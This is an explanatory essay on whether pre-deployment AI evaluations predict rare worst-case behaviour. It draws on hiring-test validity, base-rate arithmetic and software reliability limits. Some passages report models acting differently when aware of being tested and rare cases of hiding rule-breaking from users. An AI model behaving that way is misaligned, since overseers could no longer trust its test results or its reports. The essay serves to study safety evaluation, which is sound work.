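# Do Pre-Deployment Evaluations Predict an AI System's Rare Worst-Case Behavior?

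## How a test is shown to predict behavior

AI developers run tests, called *evaluations*, on each new model before they release it. They use the results to predict how the model will behave in *deployment*, which is its real use afterwards by the public or inside the company. Employers have made similar predictions about job applicants for a century. Personnel psychologists, who study hiring, have spent much of that time checking how often those predictions are right, including predictions of theft and violence.

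Before releasing a model that has passed its tests, a developer needs to know what those results show about the worst thing it will do. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a model does something terrible once in a million uses, a thousand test questions will almost certainly miss it, but it will happen about a thousand times in a billion uses. Here, *tail*, the statistical term for the rare, extreme end of a distribution, means the rarest and most severe misbehavior. A test could be a good guide to average conduct and still be close to useless for predicting the tail.

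### The validation study

Psychologists run a validation study to find out whether a test predicts behavior. Applicants take the test, and their scores serve as the *predictor*. Later, the employer measures the behavior the test is meant to predict, for example by counting thefts or absences or by asking a supervisor for a rating. This measurement is the *criterion*. The correlation between the two is the *validity coefficient*, r. It is 0 if high scorers later behave no differently on average from low scorers, and 1 if the scores predict later behavior perfectly. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review, *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods*, ranks predictive power as the most important practical property of a hiring test.

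The criterion includes only what somebody managed to measure. An employer can correlate test scores only with the thefts it detected, which may be a small part of the thefts that happened. Supervisors' ratings of job performance are also noisy. In a 2023 article on the practical value of hiring tests, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues use an average reliability of .60 for these ratings, where 1 would mean that two supervisors always agree about the same worker.

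A criterion can also measure the wrong kind of behavior. In research for the US Army in the 1980s, soldiers carried out set tasks, such as fixing a broken radio, while a trained observer ticked off the steps. Sackett and colleagues regard this as a measure of maximum performance, because most soldiers will do their best for a short time with someone watching. Different tests predict typical performance over a long period. A model's behavior plausibly differs in the same way between a short, watched trial and months of use, though this is an inference from research on hiring, not a result about AI.

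A *predictive* study tests applicants and measures the criterion later. In the purest version, as Schmitt (1984) describes it, the employer hires without knowing the scores. More often the employer uses the scores to choose whom to hire, and so never learns how the rejected applicants would have behaved.

A *concurrent* study is quicker because current employees take the new test and the psychologist compares their scores with their present conduct. Sackett and colleagues counted about 80 percent of the studies in the large statistical reviews of hiring research as concurrent. Schmitt lists the usual objections: some people are missing from the sample, those who remain have learned the job, and their motives differ from those of someone who still needs to be hired. How much these objections matter in practice is less clear. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in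 psychological testing?* compared existing customers with applicants at two large financial institutions (2,942 and 2,880 people), using the same test and criterion, and found no significant difference in validity.

Even a well-established coefficient varies between workplaces. Structured interviews, in which interviewers ask every applicant the same planned questions, have the highest average in Sackett and colleagues' revised figures, at .42. But the middle 80 percent of the estimated values run from .18 to .66, and Sackett and colleagues suggest reading the figure as ".42, plus or minus .24".

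### What a correlation of .30 is worth

Honesty tests are written employment tests designed to predict *counterproductive work behavior*, meaning conduct that harms an employer or its people, from lateness to theft and violence. Their average correlation with such behavior is between .2 and .3, according to Sackett's *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection*. Suppose the correlation is .3, an employer hires all 200 applicants, and both test scores and conduct follow a bell curve. About 60 of the 100 people in the better-scoring half will then be in the better-behaved half, compared with 50 expected by chance.

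For an employer who hires hundreds of people, ten extra well-behaved workers per hundred is worth having. The standard in Sackett's slides is whether a workforce chosen with the test misbehaves less than one chosen without it.

The score is much less informative about any one person. Someone who scores higher than 84 percent of applicants is expected to rank only around the 62nd percentile in conduct. Among people with identical scores, conduct still varies about 95 percent as widely as it does among applicants in general (the factor is √(1 − r²), here √.91). Selecting people by score therefore shifts the whole group's conduct a little but leaves nearly all of the spread, including at the bad end.

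### What AI developers run before release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes current practice as a mix of synthetic, handwritten and real prompts that developers choose because they are difficult, adversarial or high-stakes. According to the paper, developers use these prompts to stress a model in very rare situations and to learn which misbehaviors will occur and how often. They rely mainly on four kinds of evaluation to do this.

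The oldest kind of test is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions. Developers read the score as a forecast of general ability, or of an average tendency such as bias, often with little evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4 percent of the articles describing them gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Only 31.2 percent compared it with a more realistic setting. Researchers who looked for a link between scores and real work have sometimes found none. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites work by Alaa and colleagues in which high scores on medical exam questions did not predict performance on real clinical records. Benchmarks also have gaps in coverage. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which tested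 capabilities such as evading human oversight or self-replication.

Adversarial prompts are written by people or programs trying to make the model fail, which is called red teaming. According to the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the report published alongside the model, Anthropic used outside red teams, attackers who adapt to the model's defenses, and a live bug bounty. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, and a run of unsuccessful attacks is evidence about how hard the model is to break. Neither result gives a failure rate for ordinary use, because ordinary users mostly aren't trying to make the model fail.

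In a staged scenario, testers give the model a role, some tools and an opportunity to misbehave, then use its choice to predict what it would do with real access. The accuracy of the prediction depends on how realistic the scenario is. Anthropic classed a test of Claude Mythos 5.1 on running online influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated humans. Caban cites an experiment in which an AI agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

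Automated audits run such scenarios in bulk. The summary page *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes Anthropic's version, in which an investigator model conducts 2,300 sessions with the model under test, working from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. The investigator can invent users and tool results, and can rewind a conversation to try again. A separate judge model then scores the behavior on roughly 30 dimensions. Developers use these scores to compare whole models. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit, but that assessment is based on scores across many scenarios and does not show how the model would behave in its single worst session in real use.

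Tests of the same property should at least agree with one another, but safety tests often don't. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks of the same ability, such as reasoning, ranked the models similarly, but benchmarks of refusal, bias or unsafe-content detection often had correlations near or below zero with others that carried the same label. In part of the analysis, whether two benchmarks shared a scoring format predicted their agreement better than whether they shared a concept. Desai and colleagues caution that the benchmarks are not necessarily badly made, since a concept like bias may have several distinct aspects. Even so, a model's good rank on one of these safety benchmarks is weak evidence that it will rank well on another, and weaker evidence that it will behave well in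 deployment.

Tests that agree with one another may still fail to predict behavior. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, carried out something close to a concurrent study, with 17 models in place of employees. The models answered established human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then did ordinary tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women or recommending neighborhoods to white and Black users. Questionnaire scores were related to one another much as psychological theory would lead one to expect; sexism and racism scores, for example, correlated at .47. But their correlations with behavior in the tasks were weak or negative, and for sexism and racism the models that behaved worst tended to score as the least prejudiced. Jung and colleagues suspect that blunt questions about women or race trigger trained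 caution, while a request for a letter does not. These questionnaires were written for people, and developers' own safety tests may well do better.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar failure of benchmarks. Models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

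### Average, frequency and severity

Predicting whether an AI system will behave well can mean predicting at least three quantities: the average rate of misbehavior across all uses; the frequency of one particular rare act, such as hiding from the user that it broke a rule; and how much damage the worst episode does.

A model can do better on alignment evaluations than its predecessors and still pose more risk. In an April 2026 system card, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released on essentially every dimension it could measure. Its monitoring had found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts of earlier versions in its coding tool, and none for the final version. Yet Anthropic also judged that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is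 more careful than a novice but is hired for more dangerous climbs. A more capable model gets more access and less supervision, and can do more harm when it goes wrong.

Severity therefore depends on skill and opportunity as well as inclination, so results on a test of inclination can improve while severity gets worse. Anthropic said its own audit had not given a clear sense of how serious the problem could be, because the audit had trouble reproducing long sessions on networked computers.

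Some technical work uses "worst" more narrowly. Jones and colleagues define worst-query risk as the probability of a given behavior on whichever query in a deployment is most likely to produce it. This definition doesn't cover how much harm the behavior does.

### How far a model resembles a job applicant

Testing a model has the same basic structure as hiring, in that someone observes a small sample of conduct under artificial conditions and has to judge a much larger amount of conduct elsewhere. Applicants can fake by giving answers that score well but don't match their usual conduct, and models may do something comparable. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. Circumstances also matter in both cases. In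 Sackett's account of workplace theft, the situation affects how many people steal, while individual differences affect who does.

In hiring, Sackett and colleagues found that tests sampling the job itself, such as work samples and job knowledge tests, predict performance better on average than tests of general traits. The same is probably true for AI, and Jung and colleagues separately recommend testing models on behavior close to real tasks.

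Some of the differences between a model and a job applicant help the AI developer. Unlike an employer, a developer can run the same test of temptation a thousand times, with the model having no memory of earlier attempts, and count how often it misbehaves. The developer can then detect low probabilities of misbehavior that a single trial would not reveal.

A developer can also change a model that fails a test, whereas an employer would reject the applicant. Anthropic, for example, adjusted the training of Mythos Preview at several points in response to bad incidents. Such changes are useful, but they complicate the evidence because the old results describe an earlier version of the model. If the retraining targeted the behavior that the test detects, a better score may partly reflect that targeting rather than a broader improvement.

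For rare worst-case behavior, the most important difference between hiring people and releasing a model is that the model is copied. A company that hires a thousand people using an honesty test with a validity of r = .30 will make many mistakes, but each concerns a different person, and the workforce as a whole still comes out better. That overall improvement is the only reason to use such a weak test. A developer chooses one model and runs it in millions of conversations at once. Even products with different names can share a model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 do, and differ only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A flaw that the tests missed is then present in every copy and does not average out, so a validity coefficient that justifies a hiring test would not justify a release decision. This conclusion is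 an inference from how selection works. Copying also makes a flaw easier to fix once it is found, because the developer can correct every copy.

Finally, there are very few models to test. Estimating a validity coefficient precisely requires many test-takers, and Desai and colleagues' 53 models belong to only 31 families, whose members tend to score alike. With 31 independent cases, an observed correlation of .30 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −.06 to .59, which is compatible with no relationship. With 2,942 people, the interval would run from .27 to .33. It is also unclear what a proper sample of models would be. Jung and colleagues treated each model as one individual but left out some standard psychometric analyses because nobody knows which differences between models correspond to differences between people.

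Williams and colleagues came closest to a predictive study. They worked around the shortage of releases by comparing predicted and observed rates for each category of misbehavior within a release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed forecasts for 20 categories before looking at the measurements from actual use. They analyzed two earlier releases in retrospect, which brought the total to 60 pairs of predicted and observed rates. A strong correlation across such pairs shows that the method can distinguish common misbehaviors from rare ones, but three releases are too few to test whether it can distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

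## What any test can do when the harm is rare

Rare behavior is hard to predict even with a test whose validity is known and stable. Most of the difficulty comes from arithmetic that applies to any test, including an evaluation of an AI model. Psychologists had worked out this arithmetic for hiring and clinical diagnosis by the 1950s.

### Validity, selection ratio and base rate

In 1939 H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables that convert a test's validity coefficient into the share of hires an employer can expect to be good employees. To use them, the employer also has to know the *selection ratio*, which is the share of applicants it accepts, and the *base rate*, which is the share of all applicants who would be good employees.

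The calculation assumes that test scores and later conduct both follow a bell curve. The employer accepts everyone who scores above some cutoff, and a second cutoff, on conduct, separates satisfactory employees from unsatisfactory ones. The success rate among those accepted is the share of applicants above both cutoffs divided by the share above the score cutoff. Suppose half of all applicants would do well and r = .30. If the employer accepts only the top-scoring tenth, 71 percent of them will do well. If it has to accept nine in ten, 52 percent will, compared with 50 percent if it hired at random.

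Now suppose that only 1 percent of applicants would commit a serious offense at work, such as a large theft, and that the employer rejects the worst-scoring 10 percent. The correlation is again .30, this time between the score and an underlying inclination to offend, and the 1 percent with the strongest inclination are those who would offend. Of 100,000 applicants, 1,000 would offend if hired. The employer rejects 10,000 people, including about 310 of those 1,000. About 97 percent of the people it rejects would not have offended. Of the 90,000 it hires, about 690 will offend, so the rate falls from 1 percent to about 0.77 percent.

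The test removes 31 percent of the offenders, about three times the 10 percent that rejecting applicants at random would remove. A stricter cutoff removes more offenders but also rejects many more harmless applicants. An employer who rejected the worst-scoring half of all applicants would remove about 80 percent of the offenders and lower the rate among the remaining applicants to 0.40 percent.

The same calculation for other base rates, with the correlation and the cutoff unchanged, gives these results:

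| Base rate of the offense | Share of future offenders rejected | Share of those rejected who would have offended | Rate among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 71% | 48% |
| 10% | 22% | 22% | 8.7% |
| 1% | 31% | 3.1% | 0.77% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 0.39% | 0.07% |

As the offense gets rarer, the employer catches a larger share of the offenders, because on these assumptions people who commit rarer acts have more extreme scores. But there are so few offenders that almost every rejection is of someone who would not have offended. The problem is worse in screening for spies, who are rarer still.

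### Bayes' rule for flagged cases

The 97 percent figure can also come straight from Bayes' rule, which gives the share of flagged cases that are real:

(base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

*Sensitivity* is the share of real offenders whom the test flags, here .31. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless people whom it flags, here 9,690 out of 99,000, or .098. Flagged offenders make up .0031 of everyone tested, and flagged harmless people make up .097. The share of flagged people who are real offenders is therefore .0031 ÷ (.0031 + .097), or about 3 percent.

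A much better test would help less than one might hope. Vrieze's lecture slides on psychological assessment, *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (2016), describe a test that flags 87.5 percent of people with a disorder and 10 percent of people without it. A patient who tests positive has an 8 percent chance of having the disorder in a clinic where 1 percent of patients have it, and a 74 percent chance in a clinic where 25 percent do.

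People regularly confuse the probability of a sign given a disorder with the probability of the disorder given the sign. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recalls that the psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen observed in 1955 that their colleagues tended to do this. Doctors make the same mistake about mammograms. In the standard example, which *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* adapts from work by Eddy, 1 percent of the women in a screening program have breast cancer. The test detects 80 percent of the cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6 percent of the women without it, so only 7.8 percent of the women with a positive result have cancer.

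A second test can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's. Vrieze's second test flags 70 percent of real cases and 5 percent of the others, so a positive result multiplies the odds by 14. For the patient in the low-rate clinic, that would raise the probability from 8 percent to about 55 percent. But Vrieze warns that valid, independent tests are rare and that correlated ones are tricky to combine.

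### When ignoring the test is more accurate

Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that using a test should at least lead to more correct decisions than using the base rate alone. They complained that this was impossible to check in most of the clinical literature because researchers almost never reported base rates.

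The hiring test fails this standard badly. An employer who ignores the test and predicts that nobody will offend is right about 99,000 of the 100,000 applicants, while one who uses it is right about 89,600. Moving the cutoff doesn't solve the problem. Flagging an applicant increases the expected number of correct predictions only if that person is more likely than not to offend. With a correlation of .30 and a base rate of 1 percent, that requires a score nearly eight standard deviations worse than average, and nobody scores that badly. Even among the worst-scoring one in a thousand applicants, only about 8 percent would offend.

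Whether a psychological test is more accurate than assuming that no one is a case can depend on the base rate where it is used. Vrieze reproduces results for one scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. With a base rate of 45 percent, a particular cutoff classified 82 percent of people correctly, compared with 55 percent for assuming that no one was a case. With a base rate of 16 percent, the same cutoff classified 74 percent correctly, compared with 84 percent for that assumption.

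### The cost of a miss and of a false alarm

Counting correct decisions treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which is usually wrong when the harm is severe. Vrieze illustrates this with patients who have a suicide plan but deny that they intend to act on it, about 1 percent of whom will kill themselves. If we rate the harm of an unnecessary hospital stay at 100 and that of a missed suicide at 225, the average harm per patient is 99 if the doctor hospitalizes everyone and 2.25 if the doctor hospitalizes no one. If we instead rate the harms at 1 and 1,000, with the same probability of suicide, the averages are 0.99 and 10, and the doctor should hospitalize everyone.

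In the hiring example, the employer wrongly rejects about 31 people for each offender it avoids. Rejecting the worst-scoring tenth is therefore better than hiring everyone only if an offense is more than about 31 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. Among the people who pass, there are about 129 harmless applicants for each offender, so if an offense is more than about 129 times as bad as a wrongful rejection, the employer should hire nobody. The test with this cutoff changes what the employer should do only when the ratio is between about 31 and 129. With a stricter cutoff that rejects only the worst-scoring one in a thousand, the range starts at about 11.

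Critics of honesty tests have concentrated on wrongful rejections. *“Integrity Testing” for Personnel Selection: An Unsparing Perspective* (1993) argues that these tests flag too many harmless people even on the most charitable assumptions. This objection is strong when the alternative is to hire everyone, but much weaker when an employer has 100 applicants for 90 jobs and must reject ten anyway. If the employer chose those ten at random, 99 percent of such rejections would fall on harmless people, slightly more than the 97 percent with the test.

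An AI developer is usually in the first situation. It doesn't have a surplus of finished models to choose from, and a false positive means delaying or retraining a model that would have behaved acceptably. But a missed flaw can recur in every copy of the model. If the harm is bad enough, the developer may be above the upper limit, where passing a weak test doesn't justify releasing any model. This is an inference from the hiring arithmetic, and it is hard to put numbers on the harm and the delay, especially since the people harmed are mostly not the people who pay for the delay.

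### Why correlations with rare outcomes look small

Validity coefficients for rare behavior make tests look worse than they are. An employer can observe only whether someone offended, not how inclined they were to offend. The correlation between a bell-shaped score and this yes-or-no outcome is highest when every offender scores worse than every other applicant. Even then it is below 1, because the harmless applicants all have the same outcome while their scores vary widely.

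The ceiling is the height of the standard bell curve at the point that cuts off the offenders, divided by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the base rate. It is about .80 when half of all people offend, .27 when 1 percent do, and .11 when one in a thousand do. In the hiring example, the underlying correlation of .30 would appear in the employer's records as about .08 (.30 × .27).

A correlation of .08 should be judged against .27, the most that a perfect test could achieve. The same test let the employer remove 31 percent of the offenders by rejecting 10 percent of the applicants. So a low correlation with a rare outcome doesn't show whether a test is useful. The correlation is also hard to measure. Reliably detecting a true correlation of .08 takes roughly 1,200 people, of whom about a dozen would offend, so a study of 200 people that finds no relationship is almost no evidence that none exists.

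A single coefficient can also hide the range of scores in which a test is accurate. Allred (1991), in *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, constructed two data sets, each with 1,000 imaginary people and r = .65. In the first, high scorers all performed well, while low scorers performed at every level. In the second, low scorers performed poorly and high scorers varied. When poor performance is very harmful, only the first test is much use, because an employer can avoid poor performers by hiring only high scorers. Allred recommends plotting the full spread of outcomes at each score level.

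The hiring example assumed two bell curves, which rules out such differences. Some AI evaluations may well resemble Allred's first test. If a model can't write a working computer virus even with expert help, it is unlikely to write one for an ordinary user, but a model that can write one may or may not do so. Tests of inclination have no obvious equivalent. The comparison suggests that evidence that a model can't do something is worth more than a correlation would indicate, though no study of AI directly supports the comparison.

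### Zero failures in n tests

An employer tests many people and asks which of them will offend. An AI developer tests one model many times and asks how often it will fail. If each use has the same small probability p of failure, independently of the others, then the probability of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A failure that happens once in a million uses has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in 100,000 tests, so the developer would most likely not see it. Over ten million uses, it is almost certain to happen.

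In practice the developer doesn't know the failure rate p and has to infer an upper limit on it from a clean record. The usual limit is the largest p that would still produce a clean record at least one time in twenty. The probability of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to .05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of .05 is about −3.

After 100,000 tests with no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. At a billion uses a day, that bound allows up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't establish that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion clean tests. If the 2,300 sessions of Anthropic's automated audit produced no failures, the bound would be about 0.13 percent, and it would apply only to situations like those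 in the audit.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similarly discouraging result in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by asking what an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate should conclude from a clean record. If the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t), so it has an even chance of lasting as long again. Applied to uses instead of hours, the formula gives a system with 100,000 clean tests about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through a billion uses without a failure. The formula somewhat understates the chance of survival because it gives no weight to the possibility that the system has no faults.

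### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers had this argument about aircraft software in the early 1990s, when regulators wanted catastrophic failures to be rarer than one per billion flight hours. This was a reasonable demand, because even at exactly that rate, Littlewood and Strigini point out, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

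Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to demonstrate very high reliability by testing. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, engineers testing a single copy would wait over a million years on average to see one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

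Repairing faults as they appear doesn't avoid this difficulty. The most common faults tend to appear first, so each successive fault takes longer to find, and repairing it removes a smaller share of the remaining risk. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testing can rule that out only with another long run without failures. A developer who retrains a model after a bad result has the same problem.

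Littlewood and Strigini consider whether the developer's record could fill the gap. If a method has worked n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will work next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten would still leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure, even assuming the next product resembles the earlier ones. They found no accepted way to measure such resemblance for software. For AI models the assumption looks especially doubtful, since developers release new models largely because they can do things the old ones couldn't. In their analysis, combining a good record with a long test without failures helps, but not dramatically. An engineer who sees no failures in 1,000 hours of testing and ends up confident that the software will typically run for a million hours without failing must have been nearly that confident at the start.

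Language models can be tested faster than flight computers, since a test conversation can take seconds and a developer can run thousands at once. Even Butler and Finelli allowed that the million years of testing would shrink to about 16 months if a system receives only one input a day in real use and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, once computing was cheap enough for very long simulated tests. They denied ever having proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. They argued that as the number of tests grows, the main doubt becomes whether the test setup is trustworthy, including its method for deciding that an output is correct.

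In AI evaluations, another model often judges whether a test failed, and Bayes' rule applies to its verdicts too. Suppose real misbehavior occurs once in a million conversations, and the judge recognizes 90 percent of it but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. Then over 99.9 percent of its flags will be false alarms, and somebody has to read about a thousand transcripts to find each real case. If the judge can't recognize one kind of misbehavior, it will report none of that kind however many conversations the developer runs. Running three billion tests is therefore more feasible than flying for a million years, but getting three billion reliable verdicts is much harder than running the tests. Developers can learn more from fewer tests by using methods that record more than the number of failures, such as how close each test came to failing.

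### Whether the tests are independent

The 3/n rule assumes that each test is drawn independently from the situations the model will meet in use. Evaluation sets rarely satisfy this. Suppose a developer gets its 100,000 tests by running 1,000 scenarios 100 times each. If failure is random on every run, all 100,000 runs count toward n. If each scenario either always triggers the failure or never does, the repeats add no information, and the bound is 3 in 1,000. At a billion uses a day, the developer can then rule out only rates above three million failures a day, rather than 30,000. The real bound is presumably somewhere in between, depending on the type of failure.

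The choice of scenarios matters at least as much. Littlewood and Strigini insist that test inputs must be statistically representative of real use, and they knew of no way to test software in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. If a model passes all n of the hard prompts that AI developers favor, its true failure rate in everyday use may be well below 3/n. But that holds only if the prompts include the kinds of difficulty that cause failures in everyday use, and a user may encounter a situation that no tester thought of.

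After release, the expected number of failures is p times the number of uses, whether or not the failures are independent. But if they share a trigger, such as a phrase that spreads online, they will come in bursts. Days without any failure are then more common than they would be if failures were independent, and the bad days are much worse. This makes a first month without failures weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

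Independence matters most when a developer relies on several safeguards. If a model misbehaves once in a thousand uses and a monitor misses one case in a thousand, multiplying the two rates to get one undetected failure in a million is valid only if the failures are independent. Engineers once hoped to make software reliable in the same way, by having separate teams write versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli calculated that three versions, each failing once in a million runs, would together have about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour if they ran once a second and their errors were independent. Without independence, that chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

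In the best-known test of the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Part of the explanation, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to cause another to fail, even if the teams that wrote them never communicated. A monitor built from the same kind of model as the one it checks, and trained on much the same text, seems at least as likely to share that model's blind spots. The experiment used conventional programs, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for AI, but a developer who multiplies the model's failure rate by the monitor's is assuming there is no effect.

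## What is hidden when only those who passed are observed

The calculations so far took a test's validity coefficient as known. In practice, an employer estimates it from the people it hired. If it hired them for their high scores, it never sees how the low scorers would have behaved, and the scores it can study vary less than those of all applicants. Psychologists call this narrowing *range restriction*, and it makes a test look weaker than it is. Karl Pearson published a correction for it in 1903, and since 2022 psychologists have argued over whether their field has misapplied the correction for decades.

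The problem is harder for AI developers. They normally don't release a model that fails its safety tests, so that model has no record of public use.

### How selection shrinks a correlation

Restriction is *direct* when the employer selects people using the same test it later wants to validate. Suppose scores correlate .40 with conduct among all applicants, and the employer accepts the top-scoring half. The scores of those hired are less spread out, with a standard deviation about .60 of that among all applicants. Conduct still varies for reasons unrelated to the test, so the smaller differences in score explain less of the variation. The correlation among those hired is only about .25, or about .18 if the employer accepts just the top tenth.

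To undo this, the employer needs the ratio U, which is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. If r is the correlation among those hired, the standard correction is

corrected r = U × r ÷ √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

In the example, U is about 1.66, and the formula corrects .25 to roughly .40. It assumes that conduct improves linearly with score and varies by the same amount at every score, including the scores of people who were not hired.

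Restriction is *indirect* when the employer selected on something other than the test. Suppose it hired the half of applicants who did best in an interview that correlates .50 with the test, then gave the test to its staff. The standard deviation of their test scores would be about .92 of that among all applicants. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues calculated many such cases in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). Even if the employer hires only 30 percent of applicants, the ratio is .90, and random error in the test brings it closer to 1.

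The loss of validity can be larger than these figures suggest. If the interview and the test each correlate .40 with conduct among applicants, the test's correlation among the hired half is about .31. The standard correction formula, which uses only the spread of test scores, would raise that to .34. The formula recovers the full .40 only when the interview predicts conduct solely through what it shares with the test.

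### The corrections that Sackett and colleagues rejected

Most validation studies test current employees, so they have no applicant data from which to calculate the ratio U. Reviewers who combine hundreds of studies have had to get U from other sources, and Sackett and colleagues criticized five ways of doing so.

The textbook method averages U over the studies that report it and applies that average to the rest. But the studies that report it are predictive ones, in which the employer often selected on the test itself. In 1993, Ones and colleagues reviewed 655 studies of honesty tests. They found an average U of 1.23 in 79 predictive studies and applied it to all 655, which raised the average correlation with job performance from .29 to .34. Yet 76 percent of the studies were concurrent and, by Sackett and colleagues' reasoning, had little restriction to correct. If both kinds of study had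 the same uncorrected average, correcting only the predictive ones would give about .30. Ones and colleagues also analyzed predictive studies of applicants separately, which avoids the problem.

The effect was much larger for tests of cognitive ability. In one European review, U was available for 20 of the 120 studies and averaged 1.61. Applying this average and a correction for unreliable performance ratings raised the validity from .29 to .62, although 78 percent of the studies had tested current employees.

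Some reviewers have instead inferred U from hiring rates. This assumes that the employer chose people on the test alone and that everyone accepted the offer. Across 174 colleges and universities, the average offer rate of 62 percent would imply a U of 1.54 for SAT scores, but the actual scores of applicants and students gave 1.2.

Another method pools employees from many jobs and treats them as the applicants for each job. John Hunter did this in 1983 with studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a US government ability test, and obtained a U of 1.5. Sackett and colleagues found this implausible because a value that high would require nearly every employer to have selected very strictly on something almost identical to the test. A later set of 264 similar studies gave 1.06.

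They were less critical of using test publishers' norms, provided someone checks the norms against real applicants. They rejected invented figures. A review of job knowledge tests had used numbers that an earlier paper made up to illustrate the calculation. A review of interviews assumed that the employers in its concurrent studies had hired 5 percent of applicants, although its own predictive studies implied that employers hired about half.

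Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they found no sound basis for one, because they considered a small underestimate better than a large overestimate. Most of the top-ranked hiring methods stayed near the top, but their estimated validity fell by .10 to .20. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the new estimates with those in Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review. Estimated validity fell from .51 to .31 for cognitive ability tests, from .54 to .33 for work samples, and from .41 to .31 for honesty tests. Newer data account for some of the changes. All these figures are for predicting overall job performance, not misconduct.

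The researchers acknowledged that they had used and taught the old methods themselves. According to the 2023 article, one journal reviewer asked, "Why didn't you publish this 40 years ago?"

### Objections and replies

Critics dispute that studies of current employees have less range restriction than studies of applicants. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) cites Schmitt's 1984 review, which found roughly equal validities in concurrent and predictive studies. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues point out that the sentence quoted from Schmitt goes on to distinguish a third kind of study. For ability tests, the average correlation was .34 in concurrent studies, .30 in predictive studies where the employer ignored the scores, and .26 where the employer used them. We would expect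 this pattern if selecting on a test hides part of its validity, though the three groups of studies may differ in other ways.

Researchers disagree about how closely employers' earlier hiring methods resembled the test under study. Sackett and colleagues found no correlation between different hiring methods much above .50. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, consider correlations as high as .90 plausible and say that accepting 30 percent of applicants or fewer is not extreme. They also argue that Sackett and colleagues' method corrects too little for the effects of selection. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, adds that employers select on ability even when they give no ability test, because they look at education and hold interviews, and that people also drift toward jobs that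 suit their abilities.

Researchers disagree about what to do when nobody recorded the applicants' scores. Oh and colleagues object that missing information about restriction doesn't mean the scores weren't restricted. They would estimate the spread of applicants' scores from national norms, adjusted downward because the applicants for one job vary about 10 percent less than the national pool. Sackett, Berry and colleagues reply in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023) that they favor correction whenever the necessary information exists, and that their critics' examples of severe restriction are uncommon.

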